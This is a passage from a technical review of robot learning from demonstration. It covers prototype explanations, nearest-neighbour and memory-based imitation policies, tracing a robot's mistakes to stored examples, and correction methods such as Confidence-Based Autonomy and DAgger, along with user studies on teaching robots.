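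The robot also used the landmarks to act. In a pilot study, the original learned policy was so brittle that, when following one strategy, it finished the game with only 25% of participants. The team replaced it with a planner for each cluster, which moved the robot from one landmark to the next. People therefore saw the same states that the robot was moving toward. In the main study, these explanations helped people explore more of the possible strategies and work more efficiently with a new robot partner.

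A landmark is something all the attempts in a cluster share, so it can help explain a strategy but is poor for finding one person's mistake. In the team's other task, a person and two robots had to reach their goals without colliding. The examples for that task came from 500 runs of a mathematical solver, so there was no demonstrator to trace.

### Prototypes that people can recognise

Cluster centres are often hard to show to people, because the average of forty camera images is a blur. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) instead used recognisable examples, called prototypes. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) fits around an agent that has already been trained by reinforcement learning, meaning it learned from rewards for its own attempts. For example, in a car-racing game, a picture of a right-hand bend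 can serve as the prototype for steering right.

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe the calculation:

1. The agent's existing encoder turns the present situation into a list of numbers.
2. For each prototype, a small trained layer converts that list into a form suited to the comparison.
3. The program computes the squared distance $d^2$ between the result and the prototype, and turns it into a similarity:

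$$\text{sim} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight that a person has set, and adds them up to get the action.

The similarity is close to zero for distant prototypes and large for close ones, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps it finite. Suppose steering has two prototypes, a right-hand bend with weight +1 and a left-hand bend with weight −1. If the squared distances are 0.1 and 4, the similarities are about 2.40 and 0.22, and the car steers right with a score of 2.18. Engineers train only the small layers to reproduce what the original agent would have done.

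PW-Net's prototypes enter the calculation, so they satisfy the "use" sense of responsibility. *ProtoX* instead explains an agent from outside, representing its behaviour by typical states that the agent doesn't use. Even in PW-Net, the behaviour didn't come from the prototypes, because the agent had learned to steer before anyone picked the picture of the bend. If someone chose a different picture and retrained the layers to copy the agent, the car would probably drive much as before, with the same faults.

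Choosing prototypes by hand is also impractical for some robots. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) give the example of a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls, whose state is a list of numbers that nobody can take in at a glance. They trained a small network to group states by the agent's main action and used the real state nearest each group's learned centre as the prototype. With these prototypes, the humanoid's average reward was 75,113, close to the original agent's 74,931.

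Plain cluster centres worked badly as prototypes. In the racing game, using k-means centres gave an average reward of −1.56, compared with 219.56 for the original agent. Borzillo and colleagues started from k-means centres in the same game and reached 219.35, but their training then adjusted the prototypes and regularly replaced them with the nearest recorded states. The systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show which change led to the higher reward.

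Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net with people and found that it supported better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanation methods or no explanation. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system where it works and doubt it where it fails. Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study of their own prototypes with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes, and the other was told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in ten familiar scenes, and the groups gave these similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which contained new road types and red obstacles. The group with prototypes rated these scenes more accurately, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety.

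This is encouraging, but Vamshi and Yang report no statistical test of the difference, and their comparison group saw no example pictures. The pictures might have helped just by showing what normal driving looked like, whether or not the network used them. Predicting a failure is also a different skill from finding and repairing its cause, and neither study asked people to change the agent's training examples. Kenny (2024) later explained a real self-driving car through concepts instead of prototypes. Drivers became better at predicting the car's behaviour, but concepts don't identify particular training examples that people could delete.

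### Demonstrations as paths

Other systems keep the demonstrations and add a calculation or a neural network between them and the movement. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* preserves most of the trace. It treats each demonstration as a path and measures how far the robot is from it. The local policy for demonstration $i$ is

$$\pi_i(x) = \lambda_1 u_i - \lambda_2 \nabla d_i(x)$$

where $u_i$ is the recorded movement at the nearest point on the path and $d_i(x)$ is the robot's distance from it. The gradient $\nabla d_i$ points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest, so subtracting it pulls the robot back towards the path. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between following the recording and returning to it. When the robot combines several local policies, their weights fall with distance much as in VINN.

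Suppose a person carried the cup straight ahead, and the robot has drifted 3 cm to the left of that path. The recorded movement might contribute 2 cm forward and the pull 1 cm to the right. The person never moved the cup to the right, so a useful trace has to list the pull separately. For a single demonstration and continuous movement, the paper proves that the pull brings the robot back to the recorded path. This happens even when the recording is wrong, so if the path ends beside the coaster, the pull will steer the robot back to the wrong place.

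In simulation, the method did about as well as diffusion policies, which are neural networks that generate actions by gradually removing noise. It scored 85.8 on average at pushing a T-shaped block into position, compared with 82.3 for the better of two diffusion policies. It needed 0.6 milliseconds per decision, while the diffusion policies needed 65 or 641. On one other task it did slightly worse, succeeding in 82% of attempts compared with 87%. The block-pushing score hardly changed whether the robot combined 1, 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. A designer could therefore use one at a time for that task, which would make each step traceable to a single demonstration.

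When the robot receives positions instead of images, this version has no trained parts. The trace lists exactly which recordings the robot used, and deleting one removes everything it contributed. To check whether the behaviour depended on a recording, the owner can delete it and run the robot again. However, the paper found that using a random subset of the demonstrations at each step could help a stuck robot escape. With that option on, some differences between the two runs would be due to chance.

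With images, the encoder becomes a problem again. For a real task in which a robot flipped a box, the team trained a network on 121 demonstrations to predict the person's action from an image, and used the predicted action as the embedding. A mistaken action could therefore still influence the embedding after its recording was deleted, as with the extra layer that Grachev and colleagues trained. Training the encoder without the recorded actions avoids this risk. Of two encoders trained this way for the block-pushing task, one that learned only to reconstruct images scored 88, and one that learned to predict the block's position scored 87.

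### A network on a leash

*Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that limits how far a neural network's chosen movement can depart from a stored example. A clustering method called neural gas first selects between 2.5% and 10% of the recorded frames as "memories" that summarise the rest. At each step, the policy finds the closest memory and blends that memory's action with the network's output, giving the network more weight as the distance from the memory grows.

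Sridhar and colleagues prove that, with the same memories, the outputs of any two trained networks can differ by at most

$$2L\left(1-e^{-\lambda d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the greatest distance that any situation can be from its closest memory, $L$ limits the size of the network's output, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the network's possible influence grows with distance from the memory. Replacing $d$ with a particular distance gives the limit at that distance. If $L$ is 5 cm and $\lambda$ is 1, training can change the movement by at most about 1 cm at a distance of 0.1, and by 6.3 cm at a distance of 1. At the memory, the robot repeats the stored action.

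They also derive a limit on how much worse than the demonstrator the policy can do over a task of $H$ steps:

$$\min\left\{H,\; H^2|\mathcal{A}|L\left(1-e^{-\lambda d}\right)\right\}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ reflects the size of the action space. This guarantee is weak unless the memories are very dense. With 100 steps and both $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $L$ equal to 1, the second expression is smaller than $H$ only if $\lambda d$ is below about 0.01. Otherwise the limit is just $H$, the largest loss the formula allows.

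The experiments are better evidence that the approach works. On four simulated hand-manipulation tasks, each with 25 human demonstrations, a simple network with memories had the best overall result of the methods tested. Adding memories also improved Behavior Transformers and diffusion policies.

The trace can show the closest memory, its distance and its share of the movement. If that memory is very close, it largely determines the action and is a sensible place to look for a mistake. If it is further away, the network, which learned from all the frames, has more influence. At least nine frames in ten aren't memories, so they can never appear in the trace. A bad grasp in one of those frames could affect the network while the trace shows a good grasp from another recording.

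Deleting a memory doesn't show whether the robot's behaviour depended on it either, because another memory takes its place and the network was already trained on the deleted frame. To find out what the robot would have done without that frame, an engineer would have to select the memories again and retrain the network.

### A network that adapts each neighbour's action

Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, give the network more freedom. Their method, DARP, retrieves the $k$ nearest frames, as VINN does, but doesn't average the recorded actions directly. For each neighbour, a trained network receives the stored situation $s_i$, the recorded action $a_i$ and the difference between the stored situation and the present one, $s_q$. It then proposes an action for the present situation, and in the basic version the robot averages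 the proposals:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_\theta\left(s_i,\,a_i,\,s_i-s_q\right)$$

If a person moved the cup 4 cm to the left when it stood further to the right, the network might propose moving it only 1 cm to the left from its present position. Averaging the proposals also smooths the policy. Pfeifer and colleagues show mathematically that averaging has a similar effect to penalising a policy for choosing very different actions in neighbouring situations.

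DARP succeeded in 92% of 50 trials on a real robot that had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a tabletop, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 44%. On three simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, DARP succeeded in 75%, 76% and 52% of trials, compared with 44%, 38% and 17% for cloning. Averaging neighbours without a network often did much worse. On a simulated hopping robot, averaging scored 1,704, cloning 2,314 and DARP 3,546. VINN's success in opening doors therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

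In the basic version, an engineer can log each neighbour and the action the network proposed from it, and each proposal contributes exactly $1/k$ of the movement. The engineer can't tell from the log how the network turned a recorded movement of 4 cm into a proposal of 1 cm, because that depends on everything the network learned in training. The real table-assembly robot used DARP with a diffusion policy, so its movement wasn't simply an average of proposals.

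The recorded actions may also matter less than the trace suggests. Pfeifer and colleagues tested the system on a simulated stacking task with different parts removed. Choosing neighbours at random or removing the difference vectors made performance much worse, while removing the neighbours' recorded actions had only a modest effect. So a network can do fairly well when given the locations of the neighbouring frames without their recorded actions, because it has learned from the demonstrated actions during training. The full version may still use the actions it receives, but an owner who relabels a neighbour's action without retraining the network can't assume that the robot's movement will change much.

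DARP's trace therefore shows which frames were used in the calculation, which meets the "use" sense of responsibility, but not whether the action depended on them. The trace may be least informative where DARP helps most. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six attempts in which cloning failed and DARP succeeded. Each time, the two policies diverged in a situation rarer than 99% of those in the training data, although it differed from the retrieved neighbours in familiar ways. The robot succeeded there by adapting examples that didn't closely match its situation, and the trace can't show how it adapted them.

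## How can a person correct the robot once the responsible example is known?

When an owner has traced a wrong movement to a stored example, deleting the example is sometimes the right repair, but it makes the robot worse if the example is a good one. The robot may have used a good example because its memory held nothing more suitable, or because the encoder treated two different situations as alike.

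### Diagnosing the error from the neighbours

To tell these cases apart, the owner needs to see the neighbours' images and raw distances as well as their actions and weights.

| Cause | Distances | What the owner sees in the images | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad example | Small | The same situation, with a wrong action | Delete or relabel it |
| No nearby examples | Large | Visibly different situations | Add a correction |
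| A bad encoder | Small | Different situations, with actions that were right there | Change the similarity measure |

A bad example often shows a different action from its neighbours, as in frame C, where the cup moves left, while in A and B it moves right. But if one person made the same mistake in every recording, the neighbours will all show the same wrong action, and the owner can only find the problem by knowing what the robot should have done.

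A bad encoder can also look like a lack of examples. The memory may contain a good recording of the present situation, but the encoder may place it far from what the robot sees now, perhaps because the lighting has changed. Before recording anything new, the owner could look for such a recording by hand and check its distance.

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) draw a similar distinction between unfamiliar states, which are far from every demonstration, and ambiguous ones, where demonstrations of different actions overlap. They give several reasons for the overlap, including inconsistent teaching, noisy sensors and a teacher who can sense things the robot can't. Suppose someone carried the cup to the left because of a glass outside the camera's view. The recording is correct, but no similarity measure can separate it from the others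 using those images, so the robot needs another camera.

### Deleting, relabelling and adding

In the earlier example, the robot used three neighbours and moved the cup 0.67 cm to the right instead of 2 cm. Either deleting C or relabelling it from −4 to +2 corrects this.

The owner can also keep C and record a correction, which stores the present situation with the action +2. The correction's distance from the present situation is 0, so it goes to the top of the list and C drops off. The neighbours are now the correction, A and B, and the robot moves 2 cm.

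This only works because $k$ is 3. With $k=4$, C stays in the list, and the action is

$$\frac{1\times 2+0.819\times 2+0.607\times 2+0.407\times(-4)}{1+0.819+0.607+0.407}\approx 1.14\ \text{cm}$$

Without the correction, the four nearest frames would have given 0.89 cm, so a perfect correction at distance zero improved the movement by only a quarter of a centimetre.

Adding a correction is a good way to fill a gap in the demonstrations but a poor way to cancel a mistake, because the mistake stays in the memory. Even with $k=3$, C can still cause errors at other cup positions. Suppose the cup later stands almost where it stood in C, so that C is at distance 0.1, the correction at 0.9 and A at 1.0. The robot then moves the cup 1.2 cm to the left. Deleting or relabelling C would have prevented this.

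Corrections are even worse at repairing an encoder. Suppose the encoder responds mostly to colour. When the robot is carrying a red cup to the coaster, it retrieves two frames of a red cup on its way to the sink, at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, both with actions of −4. The owner adds a correction of +2. With $k=3$, the two sink frames stay in the list, and the robot still moves 1.8 cm to the left. The owner could add two more corrections to push them out, but the next time the robot has to take a red cup to the sink, it will retrieve the corrections and head for the coaster.

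Changing the similarity measure addresses the cause of the error. An engineer could retrain the encoder on images with altered colours, for example, or use features that preserve the positions of objects. But either change can alter the distance to every frame in the memory, so it may break behaviour that used to work. The engineer therefore has to test the robot on its other tasks afterwards.

Relabelling an example keeps its situation in the memory, whereas deleting it may leave a gap. But to relabel, the owner has to supply the right action, which for a robot arm may be six or seven numbers, and people may care about only some of them. *BEE* (2026), a method for improving vision-language-action models on real robots, starts from the observation that human corrections are consistent along some dimensions of the action and vary along others. It trains a model to predict the correction and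 its consistency, and keeps the robot's action close to the human correction only along the consistent dimensions. Someone relabelling a cup movement might likewise specify the sideways distance precisely but not the height.

*Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021) describes a way to relabel without typing numbers. A person first guides the arm through a picking movement, then uses a joystick to correct the robot as it repeats the movement at higher speed. The program spreads each correction over the outputs stored at the existing demonstration points, according to how similar each point is to the current situation. It adds no new points, which keeps the robot close to the original path. But the program doesn't identify which point was wrong, so in the cup example, a push to the right would also increase the stored movements in A and B, which were already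 correct.

How the person intervenes also affects what the memory stores. *Who Taught the Robot That?* distinguishes a takeover, in which the person controls the robot completely, from a nudge, in which the executed and recorded action is a mixture:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,a^{\text{exp}}$$

Here $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the person wanted and $\alpha$ is the strength of the nudge. If the robot was going to move 0.67 cm, the person wanted 2 cm and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the stored correction is 1.07 cm. It contains part of the error that C caused, and with $k=3$ the robot will move 1.62 cm next time instead of 2 cm. In the paper's simulations the program also logs the robot's own action at each correction, so an engineer can at least see how far and in which direction the person moved the action.

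### Immediate, local edits and their later effects

In a nearest-neighbour policy with a fixed encoder, an edit takes effect at the next search because nothing needs retraining. As with deletion, adding or relabelling a frame changes the action only in situations where that frame is among the $k$ nearest.

But an edit that is local in this sense can still change the rest of the attempt. The correction leaves the cup 1.3 cm further to the right, which changes the next camera image. The robot may therefore retrieve different frames, and one of those may contain a mistake that the robot had not copied before. If the robot then fails in a new way a second later, the owner may conclude that the correction was wrong.

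An edit to one early frame may instead keep the robot near the demonstrations and prevent several later errors. The list of neighbours at the edited step doesn't show either effect, so the owner should test each edit on the whole task from several starting positions.

### Confidence-Based Autonomy

So far the owner has had to notice the mistake. Chernova and Veloso's algorithm, Confidence-Based Autonomy, also has the robot request help before it acts. It applies to robots that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "forward". The policy is a classifier, a program that picks one of these actions for each situation and returns a confidence $c$ in its choice. In the paper, a demonstration is a single situation paired with the teacher's action, so a minute of driving can supply 300 demonstrations.

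Each time the robot finishes an action, the program does the following:

1. It reads the sensors and computes the distance $d$ from the present situation to the nearest stored one.
2. It runs the classifier to get an action and a confidence.
3. If $d$ is below a distance threshold and $c$ is above a confidence threshold, the robot carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the robot pauses and requests a demonstration. When the teacher supplies an action, the program stores it with the situation, retrains the classifier, updates both thresholds and carries out the teacher's action.

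If the teacher doesn't answer, the robot keeps reading its sensors and resumes by itself if the situation changes to one it can handle. Training starts with a distance threshold of zero and an infinite confidence threshold, so the robot asks for help with everything at first.

The distance threshold detects unfamiliar situations. In the experiments it was three times the average distance between a stored situation and its nearest neighbour. Confidence alone can miss unfamiliar situations. For example, if the examples of one action form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where nobody has demonstrated anything.

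The confidence threshold detects ambiguous situations. Earlier systems used one threshold that an engineer chose by hand, which could make the robot request help with things it already knew while acting alone where it should have asked. Chernova and Veloso instead calculate a threshold for each decision boundary of the classifier. The program trains on part of the data, tests itself on the rest and collects the set $M_i$ of situations that boundary $i$ got wrong. The threshold is their average confidence:

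$$\tau_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{m\in M_i} c_m$$

If a boundary made three mistakes, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the robot acts on it alone only when its confidence is above 0.6. If it made no mistakes, the threshold is zero.

The robot can still be confident and wrong, so the algorithm also lets the teacher correct an action while the robot is carrying it out. The program saves the situation $s_c$ in which the robot chose the action. When the teacher supplies the right action $a_c$, the program adds the pair $(s_c,a_c)$ to the training set and updates the classifier and thresholds. For example, if the car is already too close to the one in front, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes earlier, and the program pairs the lane change with the earlier situation.

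This partly deals with people noticing mistakes late, but the program only goes back to the start of the current action. If a robot grasped a cup badly fifty steps before dropping it, a correction made at the moment of the drop would be applied to the wrong action.

Chernova and Veloso tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 60 mph among slower traffic and could stay in its lane or move one lane to either side. All the methods started from the same 300 examples. The table shows the total number of examples at the end of training and the share of time the car spent touching another car in a test.

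| Who chose the examples | Examples | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, anticipating what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, several calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Robot and teacher (the full algorithm) | 703 | 0% |

The robot chose useful examples more efficiently than the teacher did when she had to guess what the policy lacked. But only the methods that included corrections eliminated the last collisions, most of which happened when the car merged too close to another. With the full algorithm, 83% of all examples came from the robot's requests, but 73% of the final hundred came from the teacher's corrections.

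Teaching only by correcting mistakes needed about 150 fewer examples than the full algorithm, but the car had more collisions during training (278, compared with 188). For a real robot, those extra collisions may matter more than the teacher's time. The only teacher was one of the authors, and the simulator ran at less than half speed in the corrections-only test so that she could keep up. The small differences between methods may not hold for other people.

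Confidence-Based Autonomy finds the nearest stored situation at every decision but doesn't show it to the teacher, though this would be easy. Corrections also never remove earlier examples. Chernova and Veloso note that where demonstrations are inconsistent, the robot's confidence stays low and it keeps requesting help. A mistake left beside its corrections might have the same effect, so the teacher could keep answering requests because of one example that should have been deleted.

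Some recent systems that work differently also request help. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an AI coding agent writes the program that controls a robot. After a failed attempt, the agent may identify where the program went wrong but have no workable alternative. It can then request a demonstration, in which a person guides the robot's arms through the task, and use the recording to revise the code.

### Corrections without finding the cause

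DAgger and its relatives collect the right actions for situations the robot reaches and rely on training to outweigh whatever caused the error, without looking for the example at fault. In the original algorithm, either the expert or the learned policy is chosen at random to control the robot at each moment, and the expert supplies the right action either way. The expert's chance of being in control falls with each round, and in the simplest version it is zero after the first round.

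Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Adding more laps driven by the human expert didn't reduce falls, because the laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of standing right next to one. DAgger repairs this problem, the second case in the diagnosis table, without anyone having to diagnose it.

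Correcting a robot while it runs its learned policy is awkward for a human expert, though. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that someone who steers while the learned policy controls the car can't feel the effect of their own steering. If control keeps switching, the car seems to respond late and the person may start to overcorrect, which makes the actions recorded as correct less accurate.

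In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watches the robot, takes over when it gets into an unsafe situation, and keeps control until it is safe again. Only the actions from this recovery are added to the training set. Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning on weaving between parked cars. All three methods started with 10,000 labelled moments and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay made the driver's labels worse, but they didn't test this separately.

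Kelly and colleagues considered Confidence-Based Autonomy the closest earlier method but objected to letting the robot hand over control, since this brings back the switching. The objection seems stronger for a moving car than for a robot that can stop and wait. HG-DAgger also depends on a person who can see danger and react quickly, which they acknowledge makes it unsuitable for some uses.

HG-DAgger also measures the policy's "doubt" by training several networks and checking how much their outputs differ. The program records the doubt each time the person takes over, then averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold for risky situations. This threshold seems better than three times an average distance, because it comes from people's judgments of when the robot needed help. An engineer could do the same in a nearest-neighbour policy by recording the distance to the closest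 example at each takeover.

Other variants use thresholds to decide whether the expert or the policy is in control. As *TubeDAgger* (2025) explains, SafeDAgger lets the policy act only when a separate model predicts that its action will be close to the expert's. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds so that control doesn't switch back and forth around a single value.

Current robot models still use human takeovers. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies a procedure modelled on HG-DAgger to a vision-language-action model that folds clothes. *PACER* (2026) does something similar for robots that take computers apart. After a failed attempt, a person takes control from the state the robot reached and completes the step. The program stores this correction with a link to the attempt, which helps explain why the correction exists but doesn't lead to any of the 710 original demonstrations that might have caused the failure.

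If the robot fails because it lacked examples, there is no faulty demonstration to find. But if 30 of 130 demonstrations release the cup in the wrong place, all 30 will counteract any new corrections in every round of training. Finding and deleting them may take less work than adding corrections, though removing their influence from a trained network has its own problems, which a later section covers.

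### Steering the robot while it acts

A person can also change what the robot is doing now without changing the data or the policy. *Robotic helper making mistakes?*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes such a system by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA. If the robot reaches for the wrong bowl, the user can point to the right one on a screen, trace a path to it or push the arm.

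The system generates movements that are valid under its learned policy and selects one that fits the user's intention, because moving the arm exactly as the user pushes it might knock something over. Its success rate was 21 percent higher than that of an alternative without human intervention.

Some vision-language-action models produce movements as a sequence of codes called *action tokens*, each of which depends on those before it. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes correcting the robot more directly, by inserting tokens for a desired movement into that sequence. For example, if the robot misinterprets an instruction and heads for the wrong block, the inserted tokens can represent movement towards the right one.

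Steering is suitable when a person wants something different only for today, such as having the cup on the other side of the table because a guest is sitting there. Deleting a recording for that would be a mistake. If the fault is in frame C, however, pushing the arm to the right fixes only one attempt, because the robot will retrieve C again tomorrow. The MIT researchers suggest that a robot could log such pushes and use them in later training, which would make the correction last.

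### From a retrieved example to a human edit

A complete system would show a person the examples behind a robot's failed action, let the person edit them, and have the robot try the task again. No published robot system seems to do all of this, although one could exist, since relevant work is scattered across several fields.

Another view is that people shouldn't have to edit examples at all. *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, by Argall, Browning and Veloso, argues that people are generally better at judging a performance than at judging the algorithm behind it. Their teacher watched a simulated robot intercept a ball and criticised what it did. The robot acted on the single nearest stored example, and its program combined the stored examples with the criticism. The robot's success and efficiency both improved.

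In Argall, Browning and Veloso's *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (2009), the teacher could correct the poor parts of an attempt instead of demonstrating the task again. This kind of feedback improved the policy on a Segway robot or in simulation, depending on the method. In *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (2012), Argall, Browning and Veloso found that feedback improved performance more than additional examples did and produced smaller datasets. So people can improve a robot substantially without seeing the example responsible, though they may still want to see it when the same fault keeps returning.

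The system in Tyshka and Louie's *Transparent Learning from Demonstration for Robot-Mediated Therapy* comes closest to the full loop of tracing a behaviour to a demonstration and correcting it. A small humanoid robot learned to deliver exercises for autistic children, with actions such as asking a question, prompting an answer and giving praise. A person first controlled the robot remotely while four adults played the children. The program divided the recordings into 421 actions and clustered them into behaviours, such as "verbal praise". To choose its next behaviour, the robot looked for stored moments with the same history of behaviours and copied the one in which the child's speech and movements were most similar to the current child's, so it could identify the example it had used.

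A person then reviewed the clusters. They could move an action to a different behaviour, which is a form of relabelling, or delete an action that the program should never have recognised. They could also hide an action, so that the robot still used it to decide what to do but never performed it. Hiding an action was useful when speech recognition had garbled a sentence said at the right moment. The reviewer moved about a quarter of the actions, hid 10% and deleted 16.

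In live sessions with one adult, the robot proposed the right behaviour 80.7% of the time before these repairs and 90.3% afterwards. Part of the gain came from the second test having a smaller share of exercises with gestures, on which the robot was less accurate. With the first test's mix of exercises, the repaired version would have scored about 87%.

After the repairs, accuracy rose from 87% to 100% for spoken answers but fell from 70% to 66% for gestures. The repaired robot was nearly always certain about gestures, meaning that it had found a stored moment it rated as very similar, yet a third of those choices were wrong. This fits the third row of the diagnosis table. Looking at the retrieved examples helped Tyshka and Louie find cases where the camera had failed to track a person's limbs. They concluded that the robot needed better tracking and perhaps a different way of comparing gestures,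 neither of which could be achieved by moving examples between clusters.

Tyshka and Louie's robot thus identified its examples, and a person improved its behaviour by editing them. But the reviewer found the errors by looking through the clusters rather than by tracing a failed action back to its examples. The models were easy for roboticists to examine, though Tyshka and Louie say that explaining them to therapists remains a challenge.

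## Do explanations by example help people teach robots?

A robot's teacher can see two kinds of example: the robot's own behaviour, such as a run in which it sets the cup down beside the coaster, and the recording that taught it to put the cup there. *TREX* (2026) makes a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, between methods that summarise a policy's behaviour and methods that look for the training trajectories responsible for a decision. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, produced by a person or a program. Nearly all the studies with human teachers concern examples of the robot's own behaviour.

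### Watching what the robot has learned

*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) describes a study in which 26 staff and students at Monash University taught an on-screen robot to cross a grid to one of two goals. After every five demonstrations, the program used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the person was trying to achieve, then planned the robot's moves from that. One group then watched five simulated runs of the robot's new behaviour, chosen to reflect its overall mix of successes and failures. The other group saw no runs until the end of the study. Both groups saw the percentage of starting places from which the robot now reached a goal, and they taught until it passed 95% or they had given ten sets of demonstrations.

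Everyone who watched the runs got the robot to 100%, and they needed significantly fewer demonstrations than the other group. In the other group, six people used all ten sets, and four of them never reached 100%. One said they "saw no change" in the score, "so I gave up". A participant who had watched the runs realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side" of the grid.

Participants also predicted what the robot would do from random starting places. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five.

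| Prediction | Without runs | With runs |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first set | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Next move, after the last set | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Final goal, after the first set | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Final goal, after the last set | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The people who saw the runs had just watched the robot, so some of this advantage may come from memory. The score is also generous, because it counts reaching any goal the person had demonstrated, even if another goal was the right one. Although seeing the runs improved people's teaching, they didn't report understanding the robot any better or feeling more satisfied with it.

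Whether seeing a robot's runs helps people teach it depends on which runs they see. Gu and colleagues describe experiments on a reaching task and a pick-and-place task from Sena and Howard's *Quantifying Teaching Behavior in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2020). Runs that showed how far the policy generalised improved people's teaching, but runs from places the person had already taught, or had picked themselves, made no significant difference. Showing people retrieved demonstrations may therefore not improve their teaching, because these always come from places somebody has already taught.

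In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about checking an agent before use. They steered the agent into unfamiliar situations and showed people what it did there. On one of two tasks, this helped people judge the agent better than other methods did.

Less evidence supports asking people to correct wrong behaviour. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots chose their routes. Some practised by predicting the route, some also explained their prediction, and some explained and corrected a wrong route. The three groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards and on another a day or so later, which 30 people took. The groups that wrote explanations seemed to remember more, but the difference wasn't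 statistically significant.

Narayan also sorted the written explanations by kind of reasoning. Most people reasoned about what the robot gained or lost by crossing each square, and they generally predicted its route better than the few who mainly copied earlier examples. That reasoning suited these robots, which weighed such gains and losses. It could mislead the owner of a nearest-neighbour robot, which moves left only because somebody once moved left in a similar place.

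### Telling people what to demonstrate

Watching the robot helped less in an experiment on a real arm. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a Franka arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding it with their hands. The mug had to stay upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. The robot started with demonstrations that revealed little about one of these aims, such as avoiding the laptop. Before people recorded three more demonstrations, the robot either gave them no information, carried out the movement it had learned, or named the aim it was unsure about.

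The experimenters then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the movements the robot preferred. On their scale, the best and worst possible movements differ by 1.

| What people got beforehand | Average change |
|---|---|
| No information | −0.018 |
| The robot's learned movement | −0.016 |
| The name of the neglected aim | +0.021 |

Only naming the aim led to an improvement, and it was small. After watching the robot move, people often misidentified the aim it had neglected, even though the experimenters had just reminded them of all four. Merker and colleagues' participants saw a single movement that could fall short in several ways at once. In the grid study, people saw five runs per round, and it is easy to see when a robot never reaches a goal.

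Naming the aim helped mainly because the learning program also used the name. If the robot had named the laptop, the program treated the new demonstrations as evidence mostly about the laptop and relied on the old ones for everything else. When Merker and colleagues switched this weighting off, the same demonstrations changed the score by −0.017, no better than the others. When they applied it to all three conditions, the remaining differences weren't statistically significant. People who knew which aim the robot was unsure about did concentrate on it in their demonstrations and let the other aims vary more.

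A correction may therefore be more useful if the program stores what the person meant to correct along with the movement. The experimenters also made sure the robot always named the right gap, so the study shows the best case for naming one. Even so, only five of the twelve participants liked this condition best. Another five preferred to watch the robot move first, and one of them found it easier to make a small change to an existing path.

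*Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning* (2023) reports a pilot study with five people in which the robot named a missing step in a task it otherwise knew. Demonstrating only the missing step took 61% less time on average than demonstrating the whole task. Much of that saving is unsurprising, since people had less to demonstrate, but it shows how much time a correct diagnosis can save a teacher.

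People can also use words to tell the robot what matters. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated racing car. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The other half could add instructions such as "stay within the grey track". A language model turned the instructions into a small program with named quantities, such as the desired speed, and training fitted the program's numbers to the demonstrations. This group also saw a plain-English summary of the car's strategy. Both groups could watch the car drive from any starting position.

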